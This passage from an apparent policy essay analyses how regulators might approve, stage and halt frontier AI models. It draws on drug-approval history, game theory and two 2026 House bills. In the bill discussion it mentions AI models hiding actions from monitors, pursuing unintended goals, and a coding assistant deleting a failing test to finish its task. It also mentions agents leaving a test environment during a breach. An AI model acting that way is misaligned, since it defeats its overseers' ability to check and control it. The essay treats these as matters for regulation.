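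Suppose the regulator lets Marlow open 10,000 accounts for a month, and nobody reports a serious incident. If each account has a chance r of causing an incident in a month, independently of the others, the chance of a clean trial is

(1 − r)^10,000

This falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000. The trial therefore rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. If Marlow then opened a million accounts, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300 incidents a month.

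| True monthly rate per account | Chance that the trial reveals it | Average incidents a month with a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.001 |

The trial is very good at finding common misuse, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one account in 100,000, even though that fault would cause ten incidents a month after general release.

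The regulator can limit unexpected incidents by controlling how fast Tern grows. If a month passes without incidents, multiplying the number of accounts by g leads to at most about 3g incidents the next month, on average and at the same level of confidence. Going straight from 10,000 accounts to a million puts that upper bound at 300. Growing tenfold at each step lowers it to 30 and takes one month longer, while doubling each month lowers it to 6 and takes six months longer. A sensible limit on scale would therefore restrict the rate of growth as well as the starting number of accounts.

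These figures make the trial look more informative than it is. If Marlow notices only half of all incidents, a month with no detected incidents rules out only rates above 6 in 10,000. The results also apply to later users only if the first users resemble them, and OpenAI's partners in the GPT-5.6 preview probably had little in common with anonymous criminals who open accounts. Someone planning serious misuse can wait for general release.

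Staging gives the regulator almost no direct evidence about rare catastrophes, and a trial that did reveal the danger would do so by causing the disaster. At a rate of one disaster per billion accounts per month, a service with 100 million accounts would have about a 70% chance of at least one within a year. To rule out a higher rate from a clean record alone, Marlow would need to run a million accounts for 250 years.

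Near misses provide some evidence about disasters that require two safeguards to fail together, because officials can measure during the trial how often each fails alone. If each fails 1 time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in a million. But an attacker skilled enough to defeat the first safeguard is more likely than most people to defeat the second, so the true rate could be much higher. For catastrophic risks, officials have to rely mainly on tests of what Tern can do and on the security around it.

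### The record in medicine

Drug regulators have long sometimes approved products before the evidence is complete. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a scan showing that tumours have shrunk. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

Companies often finish these trials late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA had required for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021. The agency allowed a median of 3.5 years for each. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had been completed or had reached their deadlines, and 54 of them were late. Companies had eventually met the requirement in 27 of the late cases, a median of one year after the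 deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's approved use in three. The other 24 trials were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

Most of the drugs do get a final decision. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* tracks 167 cancer drug uses that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had full approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still waiting. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, during which doctors could prescribe drugs for uses that never earned full approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among drugs that gained full approval, trials of the most beneficial ones tended to finish soonest, and it advises patients and doctors to treat delay as a warning.

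The European Union's equivalent is conditional marketing authorisation, which regulators reassess every year. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed 26 cancer medicines in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. By March 2025, ten had full authorisation, two were off the market, and 14 were still conditional. Ten of those 14 had not yet reached their last deadline, while the other four had passed it, one by three years.

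*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares the two systems using a small group of cancer drugs. By December 2018, companies had met every obligation on time for only one of the European approvals with clinical follow-up requirements, and for five of the 17 American ones. The median delay was ten months in Europe and zero in the United States. But the American figure includes five obligations that the paper counted as on time because the FDA had waived them.

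The same comparison suggests that provisional approval reduces delays. In Europe, the median delay was 6 months for obligations attached to conditional approvals and 29 months for those attached to ordinary ones. The American medians were zero and 17.5 months. The samples are too small to prove much, but a company has an obvious reason to meet its obligations quickly while its approval is still provisional.

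Deshmukh and colleagues observe that manufacturers face few consequences for delay. Congress responded in December 2022 by giving the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before approval, requiring progress reports every six months, and clarifying how the agency can withdraw a drug whose trial fails. Japan went further for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* explains that conditional approval of these products ends automatically if the company does not obtain standard approval in time.

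A period of 3.5 years would outlast most frontier models. Marlow should therefore have to start its further tests before release and finish them within weeks or months. Making approval expire automatically would give it a reason to finish, but regulators may be reluctant to remove a popular product from the market. Patients and professional bodies have sometimes made it hard to withdraw even drugs of doubtful value, and a hospital that had built its records system on Tern would protest just as strongly. If Marlow missed a deadline, halting Tern's growth would be a more credible penalty than shutting it down, because it would hurt Marlow without cutting off existing customers.

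### When the regulator does not answer

Regulators, like developers, can miss deadlines. A law can treat a missed deadline as approval, as the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 did for new drugs. This protects developers from a regulator's neglect, but the models approved without a completed review are likely to include the hardest ones to assess. Officials who still have doubts on the last day must either allow the model or refuse it on incomplete grounds.

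If a regulator's failure to respond by the deadline counts as refusal, no model reaches the public without review. But officials then have little reason to hurry, and a hostile official can retaliate against a developer by ignoring its application.

The third option is to let officials extend the deadline if they name the missing evidence, explain how it could change the decision, and set a new date. The law would still need a default outcome, since officials may miss the second date too. Allowing unlimited extensions would amount to treating silence as refusal.

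The best default depends on how easily someone could reverse a mistake. Silence from the regulator could count as approval for a small update to a hosted model and as refusal for publishing weights. For cases in between, it could keep Tern at its current stage of release or permit the next one. The choice of default also affects the terms Marlow offers while the regulator is still deciding, as the proposal game showed.

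De Mooy argues that the handling of GPT-5.6 left basic questions open about the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409: when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens at the end. She would let the developer release the model when time runs out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its basis. Each review would end in one of five ways, with written reasons:

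- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length for more evidence
- restriction under a named law

De Mooy's default suits hosted models much better than published weights.

The start date of a review period matters as much as its length. The European Medicines Agency must give its opinion within 210 days of a valid application, or 150 for an accelerated assessment, according to *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*. If any application started the review period, Marlow could file a few pages and wait. If officials alone decided when an application was complete, they could delay the start indefinitely. A short deadline for officials to identify missing documents would limit both tactics, and the review period could pause while Marlow supplied them.

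### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines may also make decisions worse. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies in return for meeting targets for how quickly it reviews their applications. By 2008, it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008, *New England Journal of Medicine*) compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times, counting how many later needed a severe safety warning or left the market.

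In their first figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency's deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, told CTV News that it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

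Carpenter then admitted missing four or five warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Safety problems later emerged with 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. The gap remained large, but it was based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings could change it noticeably.

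Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Advisory committee records suggested this may be because hurried officials cut short the last stage of a review, when they settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of whom was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper used data with clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

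The effect on timing seems well established, since Throckmorton himself described it, but the effect on safety is still disputed. One difficulty is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and cause more safety problems later even if reviewers don't rush.

The mechanism is still plausible. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, a missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone and may quickly lead to a budget cut, whereas the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and appear years later. Officials who would otherwise lean towards refusal may therefore approve a doubtful product on the last day. An approval law can reduce this pressure by requiring officials to settle Tern's conditions well before the final date, and by letting them extend the deadline if they give reasons, without the agency losing money.

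### OpenAI's framework: a test without a veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its own response to them.

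The law would also set a time limit. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model "without penalty". Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds.

This framework requires testing but not approval. The developer can release the model on its own terms whatever the tests show, so if a deadline is missed, the public loses only information. That information could still matter. If CAISI found Tern's safeguards inadequate and Marlow released it anyway, customers might hesitate, and anyone harmed could use the report in court. OpenAI would preserve liability for severe harms. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that neither disclosure nor damages can undo a catastrophe, so the framework is weakest against the dangers it is mainly meant to address.

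The institute also objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because an overloaded CAISI would let models through untested. The exemption would most help a developer that expected a bad report, because the developer would have no findings to publish. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would be a clear improvement if time lost to the developer's delays in providing access didn't count toward the limit.

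OpenAI's framework would also forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which may reduce the problem. A developer that released its model after a missed deadline might lose government customers until someone finished the evaluation. OpenAI does not explain how the two rules would interact.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach while tests are immature. CAISI could learn how to evaluate models without being able to block a safe one by mistake, and the institute acknowledges the value of having no single government censor between a company and its public. Anthropic took the opposite view eight days later, proposing that the government be able to block or reverse deployment of models that fail their tests.

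### Staff and fees

A regulator can meet its deadlines reliably only if it has enough staff for busy months. Suppose a review takes eight specialists a full month, and developers submit two models a month on average. Sixteen specialists could handle the average load. But if applications arrive at random, more than two will come in about 32% of months, and some will go unreviewed. With 24 specialists this happens in 14% of months, and with 48 in 0.5%. Real launches are probably more clustered than random arrivals, because companies respond to their rivals.

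The regulator therefore needs about three times the staff that the average workload would require. In quiet months, the extra specialists could design new tests and check whether approved models were meeting their conditions. If the regulator's silence counts as approval and the legislature funds only enough staff for the average workload, it is in effect allowing some models to be released untested.

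Hiring these specialists is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that a draft House bill implies roughly $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. It expects the main constraints to be scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work, because testing a model takes much less computation than training one. OpenAI recommends faster hiring, competitive pay, and temporary government posts for experienced researchers. Many recruits would come from the companies they would evaluate, so the institute wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs.

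The FDA's experience suggests that funding matters at least as much as the deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The drop cannot be credited to the deadlines alone, because the fees paid for more reviewers over the same period. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

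Fees also give the industry influence. The FDA's power to collect them expires every few years unless Congress renews it, and an agency that could lose its reviewers has reason to keep the companies that pay for them content. In 2012, leaders of the responsible committees in both chambers treated renewal as essential and aimed to finish well before the October deadline to avoid disrupting review staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act (FDASIA, P.L. 112-144)*.

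For AI, a permanent annual levy would be safer than a fee for each application, because the regulator's income would not depend on how many applications it received or how quickly it approved them. The levy need not be large. If five companies each spent $1 billion a year on research, a 2% levy on that spending would raise $100 million.

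## Anticipating how developers respond

Even a well-funded and prompt regulator can miss the models that matter, because developers decide whether to apply for approval, which tests to run first, and what to build if an application looks unlikely to succeed.

### The decision to apply

Suppose approval of Tern is worth 100 to Marlow, and applying costs 10, mostly for tests. Marlow could instead build a smaller version that stays just under the legal threshold, needs no approval and earns 40. It can afford to build only one of them. If p is the chance of approval, Marlow applies only if

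100p − 10 > 40

so p has to exceed 50%. If the smaller version needed approval too, and had the same chance of getting it, Marlow would no longer be giving up a certain 40. Any chance above 10% would then be enough for it to apply with the full version.

Stricter review can therefore lead the regulator to review fewer models. Suppose 100 developers face this choice, and their chances of approval are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The 50 with a chance above 50% apply. The regulator then tightens its review, which cuts every developer's chance by a fifth. Now only the 37 or so whose original chance was above 62.5% apply, and the other 63 release smaller, unreviewed models. The regulator refuses about 13 applications under either policy, so counting refusals would not reveal the drop in applications.

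This outcome is good if the smaller models are much safer, but bad if they are nearly as dangerous, as they might be once customers add tools. A regulator can attract more applications by making them cheaper, or by letting a refused applicant cut its model down instead of starting again. If Marlow could still release the smaller version after a refusal, it would apply whenever its chance of approval exceeded one in six.

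### Which products reach the regulator

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled how firms' choices about what to submit affect a regulator's mistakes. The players are a firm and a regulator with a higher standard than the firm's. Neither knows the product's quality exactly, but the firm has a better idea of it. The game runs as follows:

1. The firm submits the product, abandons it, or pays for a test with a public result.
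2. After a test, the firm chooses again. It can run at most two tests.
3. If the firm submits, the regulator approves or refuses.

In an example that fits these rules, a product's quality is its chance of passing a test, and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 39%. Before testing, a firm expects a quality of 37.5% from a promising product and 25% from a weak one. One success raises those estimates to 44% and 33%, so only the promising product meets the standard. A weak product needs two successes, which raise its estimate to 40%.

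The regulator sees a success but does not know which kind of product produced it. If half of products are promising, those with one success average 40%. The regulator approves them all, although two in five fall short of its standard. If only a quarter are promising, the average is 37%, and the regulator cannot approve every product with one success. It may then refuse just often enough to make some firms with weak products keep testing, and the average submission only just meets the standard. In this model, a veto deters the worst products but lets through some that are slightly too weak.

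The main prediction is that bad approvals are more likely to involve firms with low testing costs after a short period of testing, and firms with high testing costs after a long one. Large, experienced firms usually have lower costs. When tests are expensive, a firm with a weak product is tempted to submit early, so the regulator refuses early submissions more often. But a firm that has paid for many expensive tests seems confident in its product, so the regulator approves more readily and makes more mistakes.

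Carpenter and Ting checked this against FDA decisions, treating later safety warnings and withdrawals abroad as signs of a bad approval. Among larger firms with long development times, greater experience was associated with fewer bad approvals, as the model predicts. The evidence on short testing is much weaker, because the predicted effect was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs. If that effect holds for AI, officials should be most careful when a rich laboratory applies after only a few tests.

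The model also predicts that a higher cost of applying leads to more bad approvals, because it makes each application look more credible. The FDA data supported this prediction inconsistently, but it is another reason to prefer an annual levy to a large application fee.

### Who controls testing, and when it stops

Carpenter and Ting limit the firm to two tests. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, let testing continue until someone stops it. A company pays for the tests, whose results are public, and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. After each result, the company can continue, apply or give up. They compare three arrangements:

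- The company can apply only once. The regulator approves as soon as approval looks slightly better than refusal, and the company stops testing at that point.
- The regulator can ask for more evidence. It demands more because it does not pay for the tests, and the company gives up sooner when results are poor.
- The regulator commits to a standard before testing begins. It chooses a more lenient one than it would otherwise demand, to keep the company testing.

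Henry and Ottaviani associate these with successive periods of American drug regulation: before the 1938 law, after it, and after the 1962 amendments.

Tern can show why a tougher standard makes testing stop sooner. Suppose early evidence puts the chance that Tern is safe at 80%. Approving a dangerous model costs the regulator nine times what approving a safe one gains, so the regulator breaks even at 90%. Marlow tests until the chance rises to the standard, S, or falls to the level at which Marlow gives up, s. Its chance of approval is

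(80 − s) / (S − s)

To keep the example simple, we assume that delay costs nothing. We set the cost of testing so that Marlow gives up at 50% when the standard is 90%. Solving the model with that cost gives the other two rows, for 1,000 AI models like Tern.

| Approval standard | Marlow gives up at | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Safe models abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 750 | 75 | 125 |
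| 95% | 64% | 516 | 26 | 310 |
| 99% | 88% | 0 | 0 | 800 |

At 99% Marlow never begins testing, because the early evidence is already below the level at which it would give up. The regulator does best by committing to about 95%. Without a commitment, it would ask for more evidence when Marlow reached 95%, since further tests are no burden to it, and Marlow would expect this and not start. A published standard helps here by stopping the regulator from asking for more, whereas in the proposal game it helped the regulator hold out for stronger safeguards. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) recommends modelling AI regulation this way, with a leader who moves first and anticipates the follower's best reply, but it does not work out what standard a regulator should set.

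Henry and Ottaviani prove that committing to an approval standard is at least as good for both the regulator and the company as leaving it open. They also find that letting the company apply once, at the lowest standard the regulator would accept, is best for society when testing or delay is costly enough, because the regulator ignores the company's costs and profits. Ranking these options requires an estimate of the harm from a bad approval, and officials have no reliable estimate for frontier AI. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator that counts the cost of testing may set a stricter standard to discourage tests of unpromising products. This could apply to AI, where tests can do damage.

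### Selective evidence and evasion

In both models, the regulator sees every test. Carpenter and Ezell explain why this is nearly true of drugs. A company must register a drug with the FDA as investigational, and trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians. Even so, the company may see parts of the late trial records that the regulator does not. An AI laboratory can run thousands of tests on its own computers without any outsider knowing.

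The earlier test caught 80% of dangerous models, and a single pass left a 0.45% chance that Tern was dangerous, below the 1% limit for approval. If Marlow runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least one, so the reported pass leaves a 1.35% chance that Tern is dangerous. A regulator that did not know about the other four tests would still calculate 0.45% and wrongly approve Tern.

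Henry and Ottaviani's findings would still hold if the company saw the test results privately, provided that it could prove what it disclosed and the regulator knew how long testing had lasted. This suggests that an AI regulator could require developers to register each safety test before running it, and could check the register against computing records. Registration does less to encourage candour. If every fault that Marlow reports counts against Tern, Marlow's staff have a reason to look less hard and write less down. To counter this, the law could punish concealing a fault more heavily than the fault itself.

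Stricter review probably encourages the other responses in the table too, though for most of them the argument is based on incentives rather than on evidence from AI.

| Response | Likely effect on safety | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective testing | Negative: the model looks safer than it is | Register tests in advance; have officials repeat some |
| Less candid disclosure | Negative: faults stay hidden | Punish concealment; protect staff who report faults |
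| Longer internal use | Mixed: fewer outsiders can misuse the model, but theft and accidents remain possible | Require approval before internal use |
| Moving abroad | Negative for oversight of training; smaller for sales at home | Apply the rule to every model sold in the country; agree minimum rules with other governments |
| Releasing weights early | Negative and permanent if the model is dangerous | Apply the rule without a long notice period |
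| Lobbying over the standard | Either: it may correct a bad rule or weaken a good one | Publish submissions and the reasons for changes |

An exemption for open models could also encourage developers to publish weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which the regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify for legal exemptions, and the developer then decides how open to make it. A developer just short of that level might release slightly more to qualify. For Marlow, publishing weights under such an exemption would resemble building the version that earns 40 without approval, except that nobody could recall the weights after publication.

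### Rules for one part of the supply chain

A rule can also change the behaviour of a company it does not cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies, either of which can withdraw, then agree how to share the revenue. The developer invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add.

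In a simple case, Marlow supplies Tern to a medical software firm. Customers pay more for safer products, and each company earns 10 for every unit of safety in the finished product. Adding *a* units of safety costs a company *a*².

| Minimum safety | Marlow adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Marlow's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 9 for the finished product | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
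| 6 for Tern, 12 for the finished product | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

Without a minimum, the companies would reach 10. A minimum of 9 for the specialist makes the final product less safe, because Marlow knows that the specialist must reach 9 by itself if necessary, and so Marlow saves its money. Minimums for both companies raise safety and both profits, because without them each company ignores the revenue that its safety work brings to the other.

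The perverse result occurs only if the developer would have invested in safety without regulation. That is plausible for faults that bother customers, but less so for dangers to outsiders, which customers may not pay to avoid. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies meet the minimum standard and that everyone can measure safety. Their result is still a reason not to set weak standards for products built on Tern while leaving Tern itself unexamined.

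### Games with users, media and language models

Other models include the people who decide whether to use AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with three players. Users choose whether to trust an AI system or avoid it, a developer chooses whether to build it safely, and a regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. The regulator can punish but has no veto.

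With the paper's payoffs, a developer gains 4 if users adopt its system, loses 0.5 by making it safe, and loses 1.5 if the regulator catches it being unsafe. If users trust the system, the developer builds safely only when the chance of enforcement is above one third. The regulator gains 4 from adoption, whether or not the system is safe. So if users trust blindly, the regulator has no reason to enforce the rules unless it gets a large enough reward for catching offenders. If users trust only a regulator that enforces the rules, a lax regulator gains nothing, and enforcing is worthwhile as long as it takes few resources.

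Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, who can investigate or guess before advising users. Commentators gain reputation by being right and lose it by being wrong. Their payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than

chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

Good reporting can partly replace regulation here, because users avoid a developer that commentators expose as unsafe. Reporting on regulators is less precise, because users who avoid every product under a lax regulator also avoid those of careful developers. Neither kind of reporting would do much to stop a criminal who wants Tern because it is dangerous.

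Both groups also had language models play the roles. When users could not see the regulator's record, the theory used by Buscemi and colleagues usually predicted trusting users, unsafe developers and lax regulators. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o played the roles, users often withheld trust and regulators enforced more than predicted. When users could see the record, GPT-4o players moved towards trust and safe development, while Mistral Large players showed little trust. A government deciding whether to publish the record would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model it used.

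*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models understand a game about an AI development race. In every round, each company chooses between slow, safe development and faster development that may make the winner lose everything. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing how they had to label their answers could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. The seven models tested had no common strategy.

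Simulations like these can show that a draft rule is ambiguous, or suggest a tactic that officials had not considered, but they cannot show how often real developers would use that tactic.

### Competitors and the cost of waiting

Marlow's willingness to wait for approval depends on what its competitors can sell in the meantime. Suppose it has a 90% chance of approval, which makes applying worth 80 before any delay, while the smaller version is worth 40. If each month of review costs Marlow 3, it will accept a review of up to 13 months. If a competitor already has approval or is exempt, each month might cost Marlow 10 instead, and it will accept a review of only up to four months.

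Developers lose less by waiting when their competitors have to wait too. This may have made it easier for OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in late June, when Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market. A regulator that reviews competing models one at a time gives an advantage to the developer it approves first and gives the others a reason to look for ways to avoid the rule.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a larger race, in which three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains by arriving before its rivals but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Applying the same rule to all three on how much computing power they may devote to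 research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Devoting computing power to safety does not by itself remove the reward for speed. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could choose its own pace, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

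Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the rivalry so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. Delay is beneficial here because Gan assumes that safety research keeps making later models less dangerous. Without that progress, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger. The point about a single laboratory's restraint seems more reliable than the numbers, and it supports approval rules that bind every competitor at once.

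### Regulators who fear blame

The regulator also anticipates how others will judge its decisions. Under the earlier rule, it should approve Tern if the chance of danger is below 1%, because the harm would be 100 times the benefit. Suppose an official takes the full blame for any harm but gets credit for only a third of the benefit. That official will approve Tern only if the chance of danger is below 0.33%. Tern passed its test with a 0.45% chance of danger, so the official refuses to approve it even though society would gain from the approval.

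*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds that a regulator who will be judged once the facts are known will limit or delay approval, even when she is not waiting for new information. In the model, she tries to minimize her greatest possible regret, which is the gap between the result of her decision and the best result she could have had.

On Tern's figures, her regret would be 100 if she approved a dangerous model and 1 if she refused a safe one. If she could release Tern to a fraction of the public, she would choose about 1%, where the two regrets are equal. She would choose the same fraction whether the chance of danger was 10% or 0.1%, so Marlow could not change her mind with better test results unless they ruled out danger altogether.

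The opposite bias affects some regulators, such as the one in Buscemi and colleagues' game or an agency that depends on industry fees. The balance between these pressures depends on who criticises the agency and how the legislature funds it.

Officials' fear of blame also affects which models developers submit for approval. If Marlow expects an official's caution to lower its chance of approval from 60% to 45%, it will build the smaller version and not apply. If that version causes harm, no official will have approved it. A regulator that fears blame therefore has little reason to look for models that developers have kept just under the threshold, unless the legislature holds it responsible for those models too.

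## Stopping a model after approval

Even a careful regulator will approve some dangerous models, because no test catches them all. An approved model can also become more dangerous later, when someone finds a way round its safeguards or connects it to better tools. By then the regulator can no longer veto its release, and the model stays on sale unless somebody acts. The regulator therefore also needs the power to restrict, suspend or withdraw a model already in use.

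Withdrawing an approval through the ordinary process, with notice and a hearing first, could take months, while a way to bypass Tern's safeguards could spread online within hours. An emergency order is faster because officials act before they have all the evidence. The law must therefore specify in advance the minimum evidence needed for an emergency order and how long the order can last on that evidence.

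### What to settle beforehand

Suppose Tern brings the public a benefit of 1 a month. Someone reports a flaw that, if real, would cause harm of 50 in the month it takes to repair. Switching Tern off for that month would lose the benefit of 1 and cause a further loss of 4 by disrupting hospitals and firms that rely on it. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 5/50, or 10%. If an order disabling only the affected function would prevent the same harm with a loss of 0.2, that order is worthwhile when the chance exceeds 0.4%.

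Officials can justify a narrow order on much weaker evidence than a full shutdown requires, and a law that offers only the shutdown will make them act too late or too broadly. An order does more harm the longer it lasts, so one based on suspicion should lapse soon unless officials substantiate it. One named official should sign the order, without needing other agencies' agreement, so that someone can act overnight and answer for the decision afterwards.

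Security teams may need Tern most on the day officials restrict it, since attackers keep whatever code they have already obtained. Marlow and the regulator can draw up a list of trusted defenders and check their identities before release. Hospitals and other essential users need a fallback, such as an earlier version that Marlow keeps ready to run. The order should also state the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise Marlow cannot tell whether to repair a filter or wait until officials are less worried. Anthropic was in roughly that situation in June.

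### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), both introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would write into law a power to stop a model. Neither bill would require approval before release.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" frontier developer has also, over three years, taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must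 retain a government-licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously.

Section 8, on emergency orders, applies to all three tiers, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model made by a company with no revenue. But only very large developers have to employ a verifier, which must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
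|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developed with over $100 million of computing, by companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology the year before |
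| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| What an order can stop | Training, release and internal use, in whole or part | Running the model and access to it; no express power over training |
| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None stated |
| Review | A departmental hearing; courts only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
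| Penalty for defiance | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |
| Check on compliance | None specified | Audit, telemetry or inspection |

The procedures for stopping a model differ most in their triggers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act before any harm occurs, but only against a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

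A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons. The Secretary must add a technical assessment if he has published relevant methods, but he is not required to publish any. A provisional order can come before the finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to allow this.

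Under the Kill Switch Act, officials can issue an order only after an incident, but the incident can be fairly small. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended conduct is enough. An incident also qualifies, even if nobody is harmed, when a model hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. This last category could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to finish its task. The order must be proportionate to the incident.

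The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to maintain the technical ability to obey an order, which section 8 assumes they have. They would have to be able to cut off particular accounts, end all access and shut a system down. The department would have to consider requiring intermediate steps, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records and tell users how the order affected them.

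The bill's text casts doubt on the claim in Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses both the June dispute over Anthropic's models and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but "other structured testing" has no such limit. The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also came to light through researchers' tests, apparently without any incident.

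### Status in December 2026

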